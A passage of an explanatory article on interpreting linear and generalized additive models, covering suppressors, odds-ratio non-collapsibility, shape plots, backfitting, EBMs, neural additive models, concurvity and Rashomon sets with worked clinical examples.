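*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out that treatment meets the statistical definition of a suppressor here, because it has no correlation with death but gets a non-zero coefficient once sex is in the model. The heartbeat sensor meets the same definition, although it has no effect on the brain and the treatment may save lives. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

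### One table, several causal questions

Adding more features doesn't make every coefficient causal. Medical papers often print all of a model's adjusted coefficients in their second table, and readers tend to take each one as the effect of its feature. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for this mistake in 2013.

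Suppose researchers want to know how blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke. Age raises both, so they include it, and they get

risk score = 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.03 × age

If age is the only common cause, 0.02 is the full effect of one unit of blood pressure. The age coefficient, 0.03, is only part of the effect of a year of age, because it is the difference in score between people one year apart in age with the same blood pressure. If blood pressure rises by 0.5 units a year, ageing also raises the score through blood pressure, and the full effect is 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04.

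If the model left out blood pressure, the coefficient of age would be 0.04, by the same formula used for the missing feature in Simpson's example. That coefficient measures the full effect of age, but a model must include age to measure the effect of blood pressure. *Reflection on modern methods* advises that different causal questions generally need different models.

Holding blood pressure fixed can also create a misleading association. Suppose an inherited condition that nobody recorded raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke. Among people with equally high blood pressure, the younger ones are more likely to have the condition, since age doesn't account for their readings. The model would then underestimate even the part of age's effect that doesn't go through blood pressure.

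*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, concludes that the coefficients of adjustment features are not worth reporting, which is sensible for a study of one cause. A model built only for prediction needs all its coefficients, but nobody chose its features to isolate an effect, so a reader has no general reason to treat any of the coefficients as causal.

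### Odds ratios and unrelated predictors

In linear regression, adding a feature uncorrelated with x₁ doesn't change the coefficient of x₁ in the data as a whole, because δ is zero. Adding such a feature to a logistic regression can change the coefficient. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and half the patients in each group have a severe form of the illness.

| Patients who recover | Without the drug | With the drug | Odds ratio |
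|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Mild illness | 50% | 90% | 9 |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

The drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 9 in both severity groups but by only 5.4 overall. A logistic model with the drug alone gives it a coefficient of 1.69, the logarithm of 5.4. Adding severity raises the coefficient to 2.20. Assigning the drug by coin flip made severity unrelated to it, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that severity had distorted the first result.

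The change comes from averaging probabilities. Without the drug, the log-odds of recovery are −2.20 for severe cases and 0 for mild ones, which average −1.10, while the overall recovery rate of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. With the drug, the average is 1.10 and the overall log-odds are 0.85. The difference between treated and untreated patients therefore shrinks from 2.20 to 1.69. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. Differences in probability don't have it, and the drug adds 40 percentage points in every row of the table.

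Both odds ratios are correct. The ratio of 9 compares treated and untreated patients with the same severity, and the ratio of 5.4 compares the whole treated group with the whole untreated group. Two studies of the same drug can therefore report different odds ratios just because only one of them included severity in its model.

### Are linear models easy to interpret?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that suppressors "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret. The reply is that the coefficients describe the function correctly, and readers go wrong when they treat them as facts about the data. In the blood marker example, the model does score a man 10 points lower than a woman with the same reading. This is correct, because a reading of 70 is 20 above normal for a woman but only 10 above normal for a man.

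The two sides partly agree, despite the word "refute". Wilming, Budding and colleagues also distinguish a feature's influence on a model from its association with the outcome, and they accept that knowing the influence can help with debugging. They believe people usually assume such an association when someone calls a feature important. This seems plausible, but their experiments tested explanation methods, not human readers.

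Their examples establish that neither the size nor the sign of a coefficient shows how a feature is associated with the outcome, even when the formula is short. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also urge caution in calling additive models interpretable, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions.

Suppressors are no reason to prefer a model that nobody can read. Complex models can use suppressors too, and the popular methods for explaining those models have the same weakness as coefficients. A reader who has the covariance matrix can compute a linear model's activation pattern with one multiplication, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues have to approximate a complex model again around every case.

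Association is also an imperfect standard for importance. In Simpson's example, the treatment has no association with death, so its activation pattern is zero, and any importance given to it would be a false positive under the statistical association property. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel in this way but consider such cases rather irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation is probably much more common because doctors tend to give treatments to the patients who need them most. Partial cancellation can make a useful treatment look weak or even harmful.

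An auditor who finds a non-zero coefficient for sex in a hiring model can tell that two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex get different scores, which may be enough to raise a legal problem. The coefficient doesn't show whether sex is being used as evidence of ability or to correct for a test on which equally able men and women score differently. To find out, the auditor would have to investigate the test and the applicants who took it.

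## What replaces a coefficient when effects are curved?

The hospital's readmission model adds 0.04 to the log-odds for each year of age, whether a patient is turning 31 or 81. A doctor might doubt that the effect is the same at every age. If the risk barely changes before 60 and climbs afterwards, no single coefficient can describe it, even with data on more patients.

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum but let each term bend. Their model, which they also made the subject of a book in 1990, is

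g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here g is the link function and b is a constant. Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns the height of the curve at that value. Training fits the shape functions to the data, for example by smoothing or by boosting small trees. If every shape function is a straight line, fⱼ(xⱼ) = wⱼxⱼ, the model is a generalized linear model. A modeller can also use straight lines for some features and curves for others. A yes-or-no feature such as diabetes takes only two values, so a coefficient describes its effect completely.

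Suppose that feature xⱼ rises by d while the other features stay fixed. On the scale of the link function,

new prediction − old prediction = fⱼ(xⱼ + d) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

When only xⱼ changes, the other features cancel, as they do in a linear model, so a given change has the same effect on everyone who starts from the same value of xⱼ. A prediction also still splits exactly into one contribution per feature. But the effect of a change now depends on the starting value, so a reader needs the whole curve for each feature rather than one number. The nearest thing to a coefficient is the curve's slope at a particular point. R Project's *Default GAM plotting*, a manual page for the GAM package mgcv, calls these slopes "direct analogues" of linear coefficients, and the package can plot them.

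Hastie and Tibshirani tried their model on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. It predicts whether a patient survived at least five years from age, the year of the operation and the number of armpit lymph nodes that tested positive. They measured misfit by the deviance, the counterpart of squared error in ordinary regression. The deviance was 353.7 with a constant alone, 328.8 with straight lines and 308.2 with curves. The curves used the equivalent of about four more parameters than the straight lines, but these would typically lower the deviance by only about 4 if the true effects were straight.

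The curve for lymph nodes closely resembled log(1 + nodes), which is steep at first and then flattens. On such a curve, the first positive node lowers the log-odds of survival about eight times as much as the eleventh. A single coefficient on the number of nodes would have given both the same effect.

### One patient's prediction

Suppose the hospital retrains its readmission model with a curve for age. According to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), modellers usually divide a continuous feature into bins, so its curve becomes a series of steps. The hospital's age curve has five steps.

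| Age | Share of patients | Height (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 10% | −0.5 |
| 45–59 | 20% | −0.5 |
| 60–74 | 40% | −0.1 |
| 75–84 | 20% | +0.5 |
| 85 and over | 10% | +0.9 |

Diabetes keeps its coefficient of 0.9. Measured from the hospital's average, as before, it contributes +0.72 for patients who have it and −0.18 for the rest, and we can leave the baseline at −1.22. The log-odds for an 80-year-old with diabetes are then

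−1.22 + 0.50 + 0.72 = 0.00

which is a probability of 50%. Software can do the same with any number of features. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of a program that learns GAMs by boosting, describes each shape function as a lookup table. The program can also sort the contributions by size, which for this patient would put diabetes above age.

The straight-line model gave this patient 52%, so the curve makes little difference here. It makes a large difference for a 30-year-old with diabetes, who gets 13% from the straight line and 27% from the curve. In the new model, going from age 30 to 50 doesn't change the prediction, but going from 50 to 80 adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 with or without diabetes.

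Hastie and Tibshirani mention that adding on the log-odds scale is also convenient because the overall risk in a population affects only the constant. If a second hospital had twice the odds of readmission for every kind of patient, it could keep the same curves and add 0.69 to the constant b.

### A test for additivity

A formula's appearance can hide whether it is additive. For example, log(height × weight) contains a product, but it equals log(height) + log(weight). There is a test that needs only the predictions. Take two values of one feature, a and a′, and two values of another, b and b′, and hold everything else fixed. In an additive model,

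f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b) = 0

because the height at each of the four values enters once with a plus and once with a minus.

The converse is also true. If the result is zero for all choices of values, we can rearrange it to

f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b)

and keep a and b at some fixed reference values. The first term on the right then depends only on a′, the second depends only on b′, and the last is a constant, so the function is a sum of two separate curves. With more than two features, the test must give zero for every pair of features at every setting of the others.

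For patients aged 50 and 80, with and without diabetes, the test on the new readmission model's log-odds gives 0.00 − (−0.90) − (−1.00) + (−1.90) = 0. The same calculation with probabilities gives 0.50 − 0.29 − 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.07, because this model, like the straight-line one, is additive only in log-odds. The bicycle model with the product term fails the test even on the scale it predicts, the number of rentals. For working days and days off at 10 and 20 degrees, the result is −344 rentals rather than 0.

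A nonzero result proves that a function isn't additive. An interaction may show up only at other values, such as among the very old, so a single zero is little evidence that the function is additive. *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions* (Wood, 2020) describes an interaction as one feature modifying the effect of another, and the test measures the size of that modification between the chosen values.

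Real data can contain effects that no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce. For the breast cancer patients, other statisticians had already worked out a formula by hand that included one such effect, the product of age and year of operation. The formula's deviance was 302.3, slightly better than that of the curves.

### How much there is to read

An additive model with 20 features, each divided into 10 bins, consists of a constant and 20 × 10 = 200 heights, one per bin. An unrestricted function of the same features could have a different value for each of the 10²⁰ combinations of bins. At one number per second, a person could read the 200 heights in under four minutes, but reading all 10²⁰ values would take about three trillion years.

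Hastie and Tibshirani's main motive was that the full table can't be learned from data. With a million patients, an average bin of one feature contains 100,000 of them, while at most one cell in 10¹⁴ of the full table contains any. Averaging over similar patients does little to fill the empty cells, because with 20 features there are hardly any similar patients. If the features are unrelated and evenly spread, a box that contains a tenth of the patients must cover 89% of the range of every feature, so an average over the box reveals little about the patient in the middle.

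If the real pattern is not a sum of curves, even the best additive model is systematically wrong. Hastie and Tibshirani accepted this error and hoped that it would be much smaller than the error from averaging over dissimilar patients.

The same function is easier to read when it is written in additive form. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* describes how to convert a GAM made of step functions into a decision tree with at most one level per feature. For 20 features with 10 bins each, the tree could have 10²⁰ leaves. It would make the same predictions as the 20 curves but would be too large for anyone to read.

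### Why curves need centring

The predictions alone do not determine the curves because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another does not change the sum. Suppose we add 2 to every height of the hospital's age curve and subtract 2 from both heights for diabetes. The age curve then runs from 1.5 to 2.9, and the diabetes heights are −1.28 with the disease and −2.18 without it. No prediction has changed, but a reader could now conclude that every age raises the risk and that having diabetes lowers it.

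Centring removes this ambiguity. The modeller subtracts from each curve its average height over the training data and adds these averages to b. The age curve in the table is already centred, because its heights, weighted by the shares of patients, add up to zero:

0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Hastie and Tibshirani made centring part of the definition of their model, and the R Project's *gam.models* gives the same rule for mgcv. With centring, only nine of the heights in a 10-bin curve can vary freely, so the model with 200 heights has 181 free numbers, including the constant.

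One could instead set each curve to zero at a chosen input value, but Wood prefers centring because it gives the narrowest error bands. The hospital sees few 20-year-olds, so if it set the age curve to zero at age 20, its uncertainty about them would carry over to the curve's height at every other age.

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) also centres its curves, but holds that their uniqueness has no direct bearing on interpretability. This seems right for differences within a curve, at least when the curve shifts only by a constant. The heights at 80 and 50 differ by 1.0 however we centre the curve, because the constant cancels when we subtract.

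A single height, however, depends on who is in the data. On a geriatric ward with equal numbers of patients aged 75–84 and 85 or over, the curve's average height would be 0.7. Centring the curve on these patients would change an 80-year-old's contribution from +0.5 to −0.2 and raise the baseline by 0.7. That person's predicted risk would be the same, but age would now appear to lower it.

Centring the functions fixes only their constants and does not remove concurvity. Hastie and Tibshirani warned in 1986 that the individual functions may not be unique when features are related.

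### How to inspect a shape plot

A shape plot has the feature's values along the bottom and the curve's height up the side. The vertical axis is the best place to start. It is on the scale of the sum, so for the hospital it shows log-odds, not probabilities. Its range may also differ from plot to plot. Wood plots a model of chlorophyll in seawater with axis labels from −4 to 2 for a satellite's reading and from −0.2 to 0.4 for the depth of the sea. The model has a logarithmic link, so a rise of 6 multiplies the predicted chlorophyll by about 400, and a rise of 0.6 multiplies it by 1.8. A reader who compared only the shapes could easily miss this difference. By default, mgcv draws all its plots with the same vertical scale.

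The zero line marks the feature's average contribution, not a border between safe and dangerous values. In a linear model, the contribution at the feature's average value is always zero on this scale, but with a curve it need not be. At the hospital's average age of 65, the curve is at −0.1.

The amount of data behind each part of the curve also matters. A steep rise at the right-hand edge of an age curve, for example, may depend on a handful of very old patients. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* explains that models can perform very differently with large and small samples. To show how much data there is, mgcv can put a small mark at the foot of the plot for every case, and InterpretML draws a histogram there.

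Error bands help with this, but it is easy to read too much into them. Wood notes that a 95% band has about the right coverage when averaged over the observed values of the feature, but may be too narrow or too wide at a particular value. By default, the bands in mgcv also leave out the uncertainty about the overall average. A centred straight line has to cross zero at the feature's average value, whatever its slope, so its band shrinks to nothing there, even though the risk of an average patient is still uncertain. The mgcv manual describes an option that includes the missing uncertainty and brings the coverage closer to 95%.

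The plot alone can't explain a jump in a curve. The hospital's curve rises by 0.6 between the ages of 74 and 75, and few doctors would believe that turning 75 by itself raises a patient's risk that much. The risk probably rises gradually, and the curve jumps because each bin can have only one height. But a jump can also be real, for instance if the hospital sends patients home earlier once they turn 75. Someone who knows the hospital's rules would have to check.

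Where a feature's curve is flat, the model predicts the same outcome for every value in that stretch, as long as the other features stay the same. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted a curve for age to 157 heart transplant records, and the relative risk stayed about constant up to age 45 and then rose sharply. A quadratic fit to the same data showed the risk falling and then rising, because a parabola can't be flat and then climb. They said the fall might be misleading, but they also found that they had too little data to distinguish between the two fits.

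Beyond the range of the data, a curve's shape depends on the fitting method and isn't evidence about the effect there. The mgcv manual warns that smooth functions "tend to go wild away from data", whereas a curve made of bins usually repeats its last height, so a 104-year-old gets the same +0.9 as an 85-year-old.

Some plots also take more effort to read than others. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that such plots required. The 144 plots came from three kinds of GAM and had no feature labels. The number of kinks (local peaks and troughs) explained 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings. So if two curves each have 10 bins, one that rises steadily is probably much easier to read than one that zigzags. However, the participants had all passed a test of reading line graphs, and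 the ratings measure how hard the plots felt, not whether people understood them correctly.

### Importance from the height of a curve

To rank features, one needs a single number per curve after all. A common choice is the mean absolute height, which for feature j and n cases is

importance of feature j = (|fⱼ(x₁ⱼ)| + |fⱼ(x₂ⱼ)| + … + |fⱼ(xₙⱼ)|)/n

where the curve is centred and xᵢⱼ is the value of the feature in case i. For a straight line, this is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean, so it does much the same job as a standardised coefficient.

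Zhang and colleagues mention the variance of the heights as an alternative, and InterpretML's *Group Importances* offers the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the hospital adds a feature for dialysis, which 1% of its patients need, and the feature adds 3 to those patients' log-odds.

| Feature | Mean absolute height | Variance | Highest minus lowest |
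|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.38 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Dialysis | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

Dialysis comes last by mean absolute height because 99% of patients don't need it and get a contribution of only −0.03. It comes first by range, which doesn't depend on how many patients are at each height. It is also last by variance, but much closer to diabetes, because squaring gives more weight to large contributions. If the hospital dropped dialysis from the model because of its low average, it would underestimate the odds of readmission for dialysis patients by a factor of about 20.

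## How are the curves learned, and how far does the method shape them?

The jump at 75 in the hospital's age curve may reflect the method used to fit the curve more than the patients. An additive model's formula doesn't specify what kind of function to use for each feature or how to find it. Modellers use several methods, which can produce quite different curves from the same data.

### Backfitting

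Backfitting, a procedure that Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985, starts with rough guesses for all the curves and improves each one in turn. To improve the curve for age, for example, we subtract the current guesses for the other curves from the outcomes and draw a smooth curve through what remains.

1. Set the constant b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature, and subtract b and all the other features' curves from the outcomes.
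3. Smooth these residuals against the feature to get its new curve.
4. Centre the curve.
5. Move to the next feature, and keep going round until the curves stop changing.

Six patients are enough to see it work. The outcome is the length of a hospital stay.

| Patient | Over 65 | Diabetes | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 2 |
| B | no | no | 2 |
| C | no | yes | 5 |
| D | yes | no | 8 |
| E | yes | yes | 11 |
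| F | yes | yes | 11 |

Being over 65 adds exactly 6 days to these stays, and diabetes adds exactly 3. Each feature has only two values, so its curve has two heights, and smoothing means averaging the residuals in each group.

The average stay is 6.5 days, which leaves residuals of −4.5, −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. In the first round, the residuals average −3.5 for younger patients and +3.5 for older patients, so age gets an effect of 7 days, which is too large because the older patients also have diabetes more often. After we subtract the age curve, the residuals are −1, −1, 2, −2, 1 and 1. These average −1.33 for patients without diabetes and +1.33 for patients with it, so diabetes gets an effect of 2.67 days.

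In the second round, we subtract the diabetes heights from the original residuals before averaging by age. The younger patients now average −3.06, and the effect of age falls to 6.11 days. The effect of diabetes then rises to 2.96 days. Each further round removes eight-ninths of the remaining error. If age and diabetes had been unrelated, one round would have been enough.

### Penalised splines

A feature with many values, such as age in years, needs a real smoother. A common choice is a spline, which consists of cubic pieces that meet at points called knots, with the same slope and curvature on both sides. To keep the spline from chasing every patient, the modeller looks for the function f that minimises

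Σ (rᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

where rᵢ is the residual of patient i, xᵢ is the patient's age, and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The integral is the roughness penalty. It is zero for a straight line, so a very large λ forces the spline to become one, while a very small λ lets it wiggle through almost every point. Software usually chooses λ by estimating how well the curve would predict new cases. Each feature has its own λ, and programs such as mgcv compute all the splines together instead of going round them one at a time.

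The penalty is larger for more sudden changes. If a curve is flat, rises by h over a width w, and is flat again, the integral is at least 12h²/w³. For the hospital's rise of 0.6, this minimum is 0.004 if the rise takes ten years and 4.3 if it takes one year. A vertical jump would have an infinite penalty. So if the hospital really does send patients home earlier once they turn 75, a spline will show a gradual rise that starts before 75 and ends after it, and the model will be wrong about patients on both sides of that age.

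### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from tiny decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first implementation. The program first divides each continuous feature into bins, then takes the features in rotation. At each turn it fits a small tree to the current residuals using only that feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small number called the learning rate, and adds the result to the feature's curve. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, shows a fitted model with a learning rate of 0.04 and at most two leaves per tree, so each tree splits the data at most once.

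Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 for the six patients. The first tree finds the same 7-day difference between the age groups as before, but adds only 0.70 days to the age curve. The first tree for diabetes adds 0.48 days. After a second round, the effects of age and diabetes are 1.31 and 0.89 days, and after about a hundred rounds they are within 0.01 days of the true 6 and 3.

According to InterpretML, the learning rate is very low so that the order of the features doesn't matter. In the example, one round with full-sized steps gives 7 days for age and 2.67 for diabetes if age goes first, but 5.33 and 5 if diabetes does. With steps of one-tenth, the order makes little difference, giving 0.70 and 0.48 if age goes first and 0.68 and 0.50 if diabetes does.

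Boosting normally stops when predictions for held-out cases no longer improve, and stopping this early can leave an effect attributed to the wrong feature. After two rounds in the example, diabetes has about two-thirds of the effect of age, although the true share is half.

The program also repeats the whole procedure on different random subsamples of the data, called outer bags. It averages the curves from these bags to produce the final curves (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*), and the spread between the bags provides the error bands. An inner level of bagging can average several trees within each step.

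After training, each feature's trees are added together into one table. Suppose one tree adds −0.02 below age 60 and +0.03 from 60, and another adds −0.01 below 75 and +0.04 from 75. Their sum is −0.03 below 60, +0.02 from 60 to 74 and +0.07 from 75. Adding a third tree changes these values and may add a step, but the table can never have more values than the feature has bins. An accurate EBM has millions of trees behind each curve, according to *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), but a person can read the curve without seeing any of them.

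Trees have no roughness penalty, so they can fit a jump as easily as a slight rise. A real change at 75 can therefore appear in exactly the right place. But if a few patients in a narrow bin happen to do unusually badly, the trees can fit a step there too. Bagging averages some of this noise away.

### Neural additive models

Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with neural networks. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature and adds the networks' outputs to make a prediction. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the loss, and the modeller then centres the curves. Each network has one input and one output, so a plot of the output against the input shows everything the network does, and nobody has to interpret its weights.

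Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced values of x. They gave each value its own random probability and drew 100 yes-or-no outcomes from it, so the correct curve was extremely jagged. A standard network with 1,024 hidden units should have been able to reproduce this curve but learned a fairly smooth one. It did reproduce the jagged curve when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch, so the smoothness came partly from how the network was trained.

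Their remedy was a new kind of unit, which computes

h(x) = f(eʷ × (x − b))

where w and b are learned numbers and f is a simple fixed function. Because the weight is in an exponent, a w of 4 already gives a slope of about 55, and the network can make sharp jumps without enormous weights. On records of intensive care patients, models with these units had much jumpier curves than models with standard units, and both predicted deaths about equally well. Accuracy gave no reason to prefer either set of curves.

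### Several methods on the same data

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied this problem by fitting additive models in nine ways to ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, each with 457 to 284,807 cases. The methods included EBMs, splines, one-question trees from the boosting package XGBoost, and the fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring heights and so produces long flat stretches with occasional jumps.

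They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs, XGBoost, splines and the fused lasso all averaged between 86.4% and 86.6%, yet the models' curves could support opposite conclusions. In data on the COMPAS reoffending score, a spline model showed a strong effect of race, while an EBM variant that always grew the next tree on the most useful feature, instead of cycling through the features, showed almost none.

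That variant tends to leave a weak feature's curve flat and rely on correlated features instead. To measure this, Chang and colleagues removed all the curves from a model, then put them back one by one, most useful first, and measured the test error at each step. The resulting score, feature density, is near 0 for a model that relies on very few features and near 50 for one that relies on all of them equally. EBMs averaged 20.4 and the variant averaged 16.2. A race curve close to zero in a low-density model is therefore poor evidence that the data contain no racial pattern.

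Leaving features flat could also hurt small groups. In an income dataset, the variant's loss was 5% higher than the EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the race category "other". In the COMPAS data, it was 6% higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2% lower for the 11 Native Americans, but these groups are too small to conclude much from.

The clearest case of a real jump was in the intensive care data. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM and fused lasso curves for this feature both dipped sharply at 332. Doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332, so the dip marked a group of low-risk patients. The spline could not fit this dip, and its curve was distorted from about 300 to 600.

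The trees' curves for blood pressure also had dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues thought these probably reflected thresholds at which doctors treat patients more aggressively. But in another experiment, they kept the real patients' features and generated the outcomes from known curves. The trees learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true blood pressure curve was smooth. The treatment explanation may be right, but the trees' curve is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

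In these experiments, each method tended to do best when the true curves came from a model of its own kind. Chang and colleagues therefore scored every method by its worst result across five kinds of true curve, on a scale from 0 for the worst method in the comparison to 100 for the best. The fused lasso averaged 53.8, XGBoost 52.2, EBMs 38.1 and splines 35.1.

The study recommended tree-based models overall, and EBMs came narrowly first when their ranks on six criteria were added up. That ranking depends on the choice of criteria, since EBMs were well behind the fused lasso at recovering the true curves. The study also left out the small datasets on which smoothing might help most. Rich Caruana co-wrote both the study and the paper that introduced the EBM software.

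Later work supports the general finding more than the ranking. Liyanage and Thayasivam changed only the settings of an EBM on the income data, looking for ones that kept the AUC high and the rates of positive predictions for men and women close together. Sex fell from fourth to tenth in importance, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. They took this to mean that the model relied less on sex, but the data also record marital status and family relationship, so some of the same information may have moved to other curves.

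*ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) compared several additive models on eleven other datasets. In predicting the strength of concrete, EBMs had an average squared error of 28, while splines and the linear model both had 113. The splines hardly beat the linear model even on the training data, where flexible curves should have a larger advantage. Their poor result is therefore more likely due to how they were set up than to splines in general.

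### Constraints on the shape

A modeller who knows something about the right shape for a curve can require it. Salvadé and Hillel do this with ParamBoost, a boosting method whose trees add pieces of cubic curves instead of constant steps.

ParamBoost keeps a curve continuous by adding pieces that are zero at the split. Suppose a new tree changes the age curve only above 60. Adding a constant there would make the curve jump at 60. Adding c × (age − 60) creates a kink but no jump. Adding c × (age − 60)³ leaves the height, slope and curvature at 60 unchanged, so the join isn't visible. For the smoothest curves, ParamBoost lets only cubic terms change at a split and uses a single constant, linear and quadratic term across the whole range.

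It can also make a curve monotonic (only rising or only falling) by limiting every update so that the slope never has the wrong sign. Limiting the second derivative in the same way makes the curve convex or concave.

Salvadé and Hillel measured how the constraints affect a model's loss on 81,086 trips in London. The model predicts whether a person walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. Each row of the table adds a constraint to those above it, and a lower loss is better.

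| Constraint added | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6734 |
| Continuous height, slope and curvature | 0.6749 |
| Each mode's features affect only that mode | 0.6744 |
| Monotonic curves for time and cost | 0.6792 |
| Convex or concave curves | 0.6757 |

All the constraints together raise the loss by about 0.3%. For comparison, logistic regression has a loss of 0.731. But this result comes from one dataset, and the constraints had already been partly fitted to it. Every travel-time curve was originally meant to be convex, but the data didn't support this for bus and rail, so those curves were made concave. The comparison on eleven datasets used the unconstrained version, so it doesn't show how much constraints raise the loss.

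Of the plotted travel-time curves, only the one for cycling changed much. In the constrained model, longer rides always make cycling less attractive. That is sensible, but the modeller imposed the direction of the curve, so a reader can no longer treat it as a finding from the data.

### When curves can trade places

Concurvity is a deeper problem, because no amount of data from the same source will cure it if it is exact. Suppose that a dataset has two features, and the second is always the square of the first:

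x₂ = x₁²

If x₂ = x₁² in every case, we can add c × x₁² to the first curve of an additive model f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and subtract c × x₂ from the second, for any number c. The two changes cancel, so all predictions stay the same.

If the outcome is simply x₁², three of the possible models are these:

| Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Prediction when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₂ | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| x₁² | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
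| 3x₁² | −2x₂ | 12 − 8 = 4 |

A reader would conclude from the first model that x₁ is irrelevant, and from the third that x₂ lowers the outcome. Centring the curves doesn't remove this ambiguity.

The usual check for collinearity can miss this. If the values of x₁ are spread evenly around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero and the variance inflation factor is 1, which indicates no collinearity. The ambiguity arises only when the model can fit curves, because a model limited to straight lines could not use x₁² as its function of x₁. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines concurvity relative to a class of functions. It is present when the class contains functions of the separate features, not all zero, that add up to a constant on the data.

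When several models fit the data equally well, the fitting method determines which one is learned. A penalised spline would choose the first model in the table, because a straight line in x₂ has no roughness penalty and a parabola in x₁ does. An EBM updates the features in turn, so it would usually give part of the effect to each. In a neural additive model, the split can depend on the random values used to start training. All three methods could predict perfectly and still produce different curves for x₁.

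Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training of neural additive models. Training then minimises

average loss + λ × average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)|

where the second average runs over all pairs of features. In the example, the two curves are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, unless one of them is flat, so the penalty pushes the model towards using one feature and dropping the other. It can't tell which one to keep. In a test with two identical features, Siems and colleagues found that the choice varied from one random start to the next. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, training picked the right one more often.

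They also trained models of California house prices from 60 random starts, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for population and the number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the penalty shrank both. In their tests of different penalty strengths on the same data, the average correlation fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical error on held-out houses rose by about 10%. With the penalty, the importance of most features varied less between starts. But for pairs such as longitude and latitude, importance split into two clusters, because some models kept one feature and some kept the other. Any single model is easier to read, but its reader may not suspect that another start would have kept the other feature.

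Correlated contributions are sometimes correct. Among the six patients, age and diabetes both lengthen the stay, and older patients have diabetes more often. The true contributions of age and diabetes are therefore correlated, and a strong enough penalty on correlation would distort them.

### All the nearly best models

Exact concurvity is an extreme case of a common situation, in which many different models are almost as good as the best one. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, and is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for additive models made of steps. The loss includes a penalty on the number of steps, which keeps the models sparse.

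Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is a list of heights, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per height. Near the best model, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance in each direction, so the models below a given loss approximately fill an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. Zhong and colleagues start from this ellipsoid and adjust it to be as large as possible while nearly all of it stays inside the true set of models below that loss. They can then slice it to get models with fewer steps, and each slice takes less than a millisecond.

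The bowl also shows that the curves are most uncertain in bins with few cases. If we move one height by d from its best value and leave the rest alone, the loss rises by about ½kd², where k is roughly proportional to the share of cases in that bin. If we let the loss rise by up to ε, the height can move by about √(2ε/k). So if one bin has a hundredth as many cases as another, its height can move about ten times as far.

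Zhong and colleagues looked again at the dip in the PF ratio, allowing losses up to 1% above the lowest. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, while some of the others had an upward jump. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because the bin contains only 0.012% of the cases.

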